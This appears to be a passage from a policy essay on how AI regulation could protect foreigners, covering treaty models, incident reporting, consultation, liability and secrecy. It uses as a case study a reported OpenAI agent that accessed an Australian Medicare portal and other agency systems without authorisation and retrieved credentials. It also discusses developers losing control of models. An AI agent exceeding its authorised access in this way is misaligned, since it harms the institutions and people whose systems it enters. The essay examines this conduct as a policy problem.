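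Congress could remove most of these doubts, or override most of the state laws, by passing a statute. The president cannot do so alone. Holland & Knight's *Trump's Second-Term Executive Orders (2025–2026)* describes an order telling the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission to begin overriding conflicting state rules on AI disclosure and on altering models' outputs. Each agency can do this only within the powers Congress has given it. The FCC lost its 1986 dispute over state telephone rules on that principle.

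### What a silent statute allows

Suppose Congress created an AI regulator and told it to license frontier models in the interest of "public safety", without saying whose. The regulator could certainly treat harm abroad as evidence of danger at home. An AI agent that broke into an Australian health portal might break into an American one next, so the regulator could demand details of the first break-in and require a fix without claiming to protect Australians.

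It could probably also count foreign deaths as an extra reason for a precaution that domestic benefits already justify. Wilkey's opinion supports this, and so does the ruling that let the Energy Department count global climate benefits under a statute that did not mention them. Even a January 2025 order by President Trump, reproduced in a court filing from Public Justice (2026), implies that agencies may sometimes evaluate a rule's global effects, since it requires them to report those effects separately "whenever evaluated".

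The regulator's legal case would be much weaker if foreign deaths were its only reason for blocking a release. A court can strike down a decision that rests on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the EPA had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because doing so might weaken the president's position in climate negotiations. The Supreme Court rejected that reason as unrelated to the statute. A developer could make the same argument against a regulator that delayed its model solely to protect people in Kenya. If the delay were very costly, the developer could also argue that courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance.

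The regulator's best reply would be the Supreme Court's 1804 rule that judges should not read an act of Congress to violate international law if another reading is possible. If the no-harm rule covers AI, judges should read "public safety" to let an agency prevent serious harm to other countries. But the government's own lawyers might refuse to make that argument, since the United States has denied that a general duty of this kind applies to cyber operations.

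A regulator whose statute does not mention foreigners can often protect them along with its own public, but it needs new law to protect them when nobody at home is in danger. It also needs new law to govern a foreign company's conduct that has no effect at home, or to let people abroad sue it for ignoring them. It may also need new law to send confidential incident reports to another government, because the power to collect information does not automatically include the power to share it.

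## What a mandate that covers foreigners would need

A legislature that wants its AI regulator to protect people abroad could ask for anything from a few extra lines in an analysis to a fixed weight on every foreign death. The table lists six provisions, from least to most demanding, and shows which of the four views supports each. A legislature could adopt any provision without the others.

| Provision | Domestic welfare | Self-interest | No-harm | Cosmopolitan |
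|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report effects abroad separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warn affected governments by a deadline | If warnings are mutual | If warnings are mutual | Yes | Yes |
| Consult exposed countries before approval | No | With countries that can do the same in return | Yes | Yes |
| Let foreigners comment or complain | As a source of information | As a source of information | Yes, about serious harm | Yes |
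| Require precautions against serious harm abroad | No | Only if the harm would rebound | Yes | Usually |
| Give foreign losses a set weight | A fraction at most | A fraction at most | Not needed | Yes, full weight |

### Reporting effects abroad

An agency can estimate and publish a rule's effects on foreigners without counting those effects in its decision. For the hypothetical rule discussed earlier, it would report that the safeguards should prevent 20 deaths at home and 180 abroad, then base its decision on the 20 alone. Some defenders of counting only domestic effects already want agencies to publish both figures. Diplomats could also use the estimates when bargaining with other governments.

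The OECD has advised countries since 2012 to consider international effects when they write rules. In 2022 it adopted a recommendation that governments coordinate international regulatory cooperation across ministries, build it into domestic rulemaking and cooperate with other countries. A duty to report foreign effects would fit the part about rulemaking. But the recommendation is not binding, and the OECD defines cooperation so broadly that a government could follow the advice by aligning technical standards with its neighbours, without counting deaths abroad.

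An agency could meet a reporting duty with one vague sentence about uncertainty, so the statute should list what the agency must publish, such as the expected number of deaths in other countries and the languages in which the developer tested its safeguards.

### Warning other governments

The best working model for warning other countries is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation two days later. IAEA members adopted the convention that September, and it came into force a month later, after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had agreed to be bound by it.

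The convention applies when an accident has released, or probably will release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. It covers private companies as well as the state. The government responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected, then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release and the likely course of events. It must update this information and, as far as practicable, respond promptly when an affected country asks for more. Every member also names a contact point that is always available.

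The treaty has weaknesses that an AI version could avoid. It uses the word "forthwith" instead of a deadline in hours, so a slow government can argue that it acted in time. A country can also opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins.

An AI law would need a fixed deadline for reporting incidents, perhaps the 72 hours that New York and Illinois have chosen, and a clear trigger. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that a rule that waits for confirmed harm will often act too late. For example, a developer whose model has been stolen may never see what the thieves do with it. They would call for an immediate alert if a model helps someone with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody steals its weights, or if the developer loses control of it. For other incidents, the decision would depend on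 how severe the harm is and whether it can spread across borders.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) sorts incidents into those that require countries to coordinate, those that call only for an alert, and those that need no international response. A near miss can justify an alert.

Warnings take little effort to give, and the Corfu Channel judgment already supports a duty to give them when a government knows of a danger on its territory. The domestic-welfare and self-interest views can support a mutual warning scheme because Americans would benefit from hearing about dangerous foreign models. Malawi has no frontier developers to report on, but including it would require little more than sending an email.

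Few countries are ready to take part. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Consulting exposed countries before approval

Unlike a warning, which comes after something has gone wrong, consultation gives other countries a chance to prevent it. European governments have consulted each other on large construction projects since 1997 under the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), usually called the Espoo Convention. The treaty, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), had 43 parties by July 2009, according to UNECE's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention*.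 The United States signed it but never ratified it, and China has not joined.

When a listed project is likely to cause significant harm across a border, the process runs as follows:

1. The country planning the project notifies the countries that may be affected, no later than it tells its own public.
2. Each of them replies by a stated deadline. If it doesn't reply or declines to take part, the process ends for that country.
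3. The planning country shares its environmental assessment. People in the affected areas abroad get the same opportunity to comment as people at home.
4. The governments discuss ways to reduce the harm and alternatives to the project, including dropping it.
5. The planning country takes "due account" of the assessment, comments and discussions, then sends the others its decision and its reasons.

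The affected country has no veto. If the governments disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can ask an inquiry commission for advice. Romania did this over a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta. In 2006 the commission found that significant harm was likely, but Ukraine went on with the canal.

The Espoo procedure would suit an American decision about whether to let a developer test a risky agent on a million Kenyans. American officials would have to tell Kenya before the trial, hear from Kenyans and explain their decision. The procedure suits a worldwide release less well. The convention reasonably excludes effects that are "exclusively of a global nature", since a danger that threatens every country equally would require consulting all of them. Speed is also a problem, because governments plan reactors and motorways over years, while developers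 release new models every few months.

The no-harm view offers the clearest support for requiring a regulator to consult other countries, because the International Court of Justice includes notice and consultation in due diligence. Benvenisti's version of trusteeship would also require the regulator to give foreigners a hearing. A regulator following national self-interest would consult China about a shared catastrophe but have little reason to consult Malawi.

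### Comments and complaints

Consultation between governments can miss people whose own government ignores them. A statute could allow anyone affected by a model, wherever they live, to comment before a licensing decision or complain afterwards. In the United States, foreigners can already comment on most proposed regulations, but that right doesn't automatically extend to a decision about a single product.

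A working model also exists for handling cross-border complaints. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must maintain a contact point that hears complaints about how those companies behave, including abroad. The contact point can offer mediation but cannot order a company to do anything. An AI regulator would have more power, since it could investigate and change the terms of a licence.

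A complaint system would be most useful for harm that AI systems cause abroad. One theft from a mobile money account in Kenya is far too small to trigger a warning, but a hundred complaints about such thefts might reveal that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili, which the developer's home regulator might not otherwise discover. For this reason, Gomez and Machado want regulators to assess related incidents together. They note that the necessary information is often scattered among companies that don't share it.

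The regulator should have to answer reports within a fixed time and give reasons. California already accepts incident reports from any member of the public, but it doesn't have to answer them, which makes them easy to ignore.

### What these rules would have changed in the Medicare breach

The table shows how the delays after the breach would have been affected if, in June 2026, American law had required developers to report unauthorised access to a foreign government's systems within 72 hours of discovering it, and Australia had had a national contact point staffed around the clock.

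| Period | Cause of delay | Length | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 54 days | None |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had not told Australia | 29 days | Cut to 3 days |
| 10 to 11 September | Nobody read the email | 1.5 days | Removed |
| 11 to 15 September | Services Australia checked the report before it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | About 4 days | Removed, because the contact point would hear directly, though the checks would still take time |
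| 15 to about 19 September | The news had not reached the Prime Minister's office or the National Cyber Security Coordinator | About 4 days | Removed if the contact point told them at once |
| About 19 to 24 September | The government had not told the public | About 5 days | None |

The contact point would have heard about the breach by 15 August. That is 31 days before Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate and about 35 days before the news reached the Prime Minister's office, but 57 days after the breach. The longest delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, and only better monitoring would have shortened it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an article from a site that tracks AI incidents, says the company found the breach while reviewing earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face hack in July.

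OpenAI said it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The nuclear convention requires governments to report what they know without waiting and correct it later. Waiting didn't make OpenAI's first account reliable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company's later public statement said the agent had retrieved some.

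The threshold for notification would have mattered as much as the deadline. OpenAI used its own disclosure thresholds, which its public statement did not fully explain. It notified Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The company thought the activity at the institute fell below its thresholds because the agents seemed to have obtained only public data.

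A rule that required proof of hacking would have caused disputes too. The cybersecurity news site The Record found that the Medicare portal's code directed visitors' queries to an address that needed no login, so the agent may have used part of the site as intended. Gomez and Machado's test would avoid this dispute. If the agent's unauthorised actions counted as a loss of control, the breach would call for an immediate international response, and otherwise it would probably justify an alert.

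The rules would have helped less with problems inside Services Australia. Information Age reports that OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September. The agency has also been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that it reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 cases, it took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it. These delays are a good reason to send foreign warnings to a national contact point as well as to the agency affected.

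A right to complain would not have helped Australia before 10 September, because it did not know about the breach. Deputy Prime Minister Marles met Altman earlier that month and says Altman did not mention it. After that date, Australia could have used the right to ask an American regulator to obtain the agent's activity logs and check OpenAI's account against them.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and offers to help work out how developers should disclose such incidents. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, although Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia to Mandate AI Breach Reporting, Create Regulator After OpenAI Breach* (2026)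 reports that AI companies will have to disclose breaches. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the review set no start date.

Malawi would find such a law much harder to enforce than Australia would, so a duty in the developer's home country would help Malawi more.

### Required precautions and set weights

A regulator that reports, warns, consults and hears complaints may still approve a model it expects to kill people abroad. A stronger statute would bar the regulator from licensing a model that poses a serious risk of large-scale physical harm in any country unless the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. The FAA's casualty limit for rocket launches already works somewhat like this, since it protects people abroad whether or not the launch benefits Americans.

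This provision would require the $200 million safeguard against a blackout in South Asia, which would fail a domestic analysis at any price. It closely follows the no-harm view, which also requires developers to take proper care but not to remove every danger. Cosmopolitans would usually support it, but would want an exception for precautions that cause more deaths abroad than they prevent.

Giving foreign losses a fixed weight goes further, because it also covers small harms and lost benefits. The legislature would have to choose the weight, say how to value a life abroad, and apply the same weight to what foreigners lose from a delay. It should put these choices in the statute, because a weight that an agency set for itself could disappear with a change of president, as the global carbon figure did.

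### Certifying whole countries

These provisions would work better if several countries adopted them together. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country's regulation met agreed minimum standards, while domestic regulators continued to inspect their own developers. Foreign inspectors would therefore have less access to developers' secrets.

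Trade restrictions would pressure countries to become certified. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that uncertified countries made with AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification might require a country to adopt these bans. Enforcement would then be automatic unless countries acted together to prevent it, so it would not need the joint action that enforcement normally requires.

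Aviation already uses a similar method. When the FAA finds that another country oversees its airlines poorly, it stops those airlines from adding flights to the United States. Trager and colleagues took aviation, shipping and the international rules against money laundering as their models.

The plan would give countries without frontier developers seats on the organisation's board, and the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lacked the staff to do so. Kenya would gain some influence over the standards that American developers had to meet. But Kenya would have little power to enforce those standards, since refusing American AI would probably hurt it more than the United States.

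Trager and colleagues hoped that a summit would set milestones and that countries would agree on the structure within the following six months. Several summits have since taken place, but governments have not created the organisation. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but does not certify anyone. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference was still recommending that countries coordinate how they verify safety commitments.

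A US rule from January 2025 resembled the part of the plan about chips. It sorted countries into tiers that determined how many advanced AI chips they could buy. But the tiers mostly reflected how far the US government trusted each country to keep the chips from US rivals. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most companies had to comply.

### Compensating victims abroad

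Foreign victims may also want compensation, but the law gives them little help in getting it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. Had he sued, a court would have had to decide whether it had jurisdiction and which country's law applied. It is even harder to settle who is responsible when a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

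Suing in the developer's home country may not work either. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant owned by an American company's subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A federal judge in New York sent the victims' claims to the Indian courts, and in 1989 the company settled for $470 million. Kenyans harmed by an American AI model might have a better argument for suing in an American court if the developer made its mistakes in California.

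Tran looks to nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries for other methods. Under the main nuclear liability treaties, a plant's operator must pay even if it was not careless, usually up to a limit and with insurance to cover the claims. Victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault, and courts must not treat foreigners from member countries worse than residents. This approach would suit accidents caused by a developer's own agent, but it would work less well for misuse because a criminal could use a model from any of several companies.

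During the Covid-19 pandemic, the international vaccine programme COVAX compensated people in poorer countries for rare serious injuries without making them prove fault. It funded this with a small levy on each dose. If OpenAI paid a similar levy of 10 cents a year for each of its roughly one billion users, it would raise $100 million, enough to repay a million people who had each lost $100. Tran questions whether governments should use public money to insure a private technology whose public benefit is less clear than a vaccine's, but a levy on developers would avoid that objection.

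The no-harm view supports compensation most directly, since the company that creates a danger should answer for it. Cosmopolitans would agree but would usually prefer prevention. National self-interest supports a mutual scheme between countries whose developers endanger each other's people, but not a scheme that pays Malawians.

The main objection to liability in the home country is that it would burden only the stricter country's companies. Suppose American courts awarded $5 million for a death in Kenya and Kenyan courts awarded $100,000. An American developer sued at home would pay 50 times as much as a Chinese rival sued in Nairobi, and the rival might never pay.

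Applying the law of the place where the harm occurred would remove much of this difference, because both companies would owe $100,000. But such a small award gives a developer little reason to be careful, and Kenya would still have to collect it from both. A country with a valuable market could instead require every developer selling there to carry insurance that covers victims in any country. That would treat American and Chinese companies alike in the American market, though a developer that didn't sell there would avoid the requirement.

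### Secrets and adversaries

The nuclear convention lets a government send accident information in confidence, which limits how the recipient may use it, and the Espoo Convention leaves national laws on trade secrets and security in force. AI warnings could usually leave out the most valuable secrets. Australia needed to know which system the agent had entered, what it had copied and how to close the gap, but not the model's weights or training methods.

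Warning an adversary is more dangerous. Suppose tests show that a model can break into a type of controller used in power stations around the world. Telling every government before the manufacturer has a fix would reveal the weakness to several that employ hackers. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft suspects that the rule helps Chinese state hackers. A regulator should therefore normally tell the manufacturer first and wait until a fix is ready before telling other governments, unless an attack has begun.

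Sometimes the safest course is to warn a rival country at once. If criminals stole a model that could help them make a contagious virus, American officials would want Chinese companies that sell synthetic DNA to watch for suspicious orders.

A statute would almost certainly let the government withhold a warning on national security grounds. Officials could misuse that exception to hide an embarrassment or to keep secret a flaw that their own spies were using. Congress could limit such misuse by requiring a senior official to record the reasons and send them to a legislative committee, but the foreign victims would still not be warned.

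### Delay, staff and governments that do not speak for their people

A foreign government could use consultation to slow its competitors. China might object to every American release, or a European government might demand studies to give a local company time to catch up. The Espoo Convention offers some protection against this because countries must reply by a deadline and cannot veto the project. An AI law could also require evidence of harm to the objecting country's people, and let the release go ahead while officials considered a late complaint. But a rival could learn from early notice what a developer was about to launch.

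Consulting on general standards would reduce this problem. A regulator could ask other countries once a year which languages and local services developers should test, then apply the answers to every model. It would have to consult separately only about unusual cases, such as a trial in one country.

If an agency reviewed 20 models a year and consulted 190 governments about each, it would have to send 3,800 notices and read the replies. Many governments lack the experts to answer usefully. Regional bodies could reply for several countries at once, and developers could pay for the work through licence fees. Anyone with a chatbot can now produce thousands of plausible complaints, so the regulator would also need a way to group duplicates and detect fakes.

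Some governments would give answers that their people reject. One might call a model dangerous because dissidents use it to write leaflets, or welcome a surveillance tool that its citizens fear. A regulator should treat such answers as evidence about possible harm, and may reject them. It should also hear directly from residents of the foreign country, as the Espoo Convention allows, and keep their names confidential if they might be punished for complaining.
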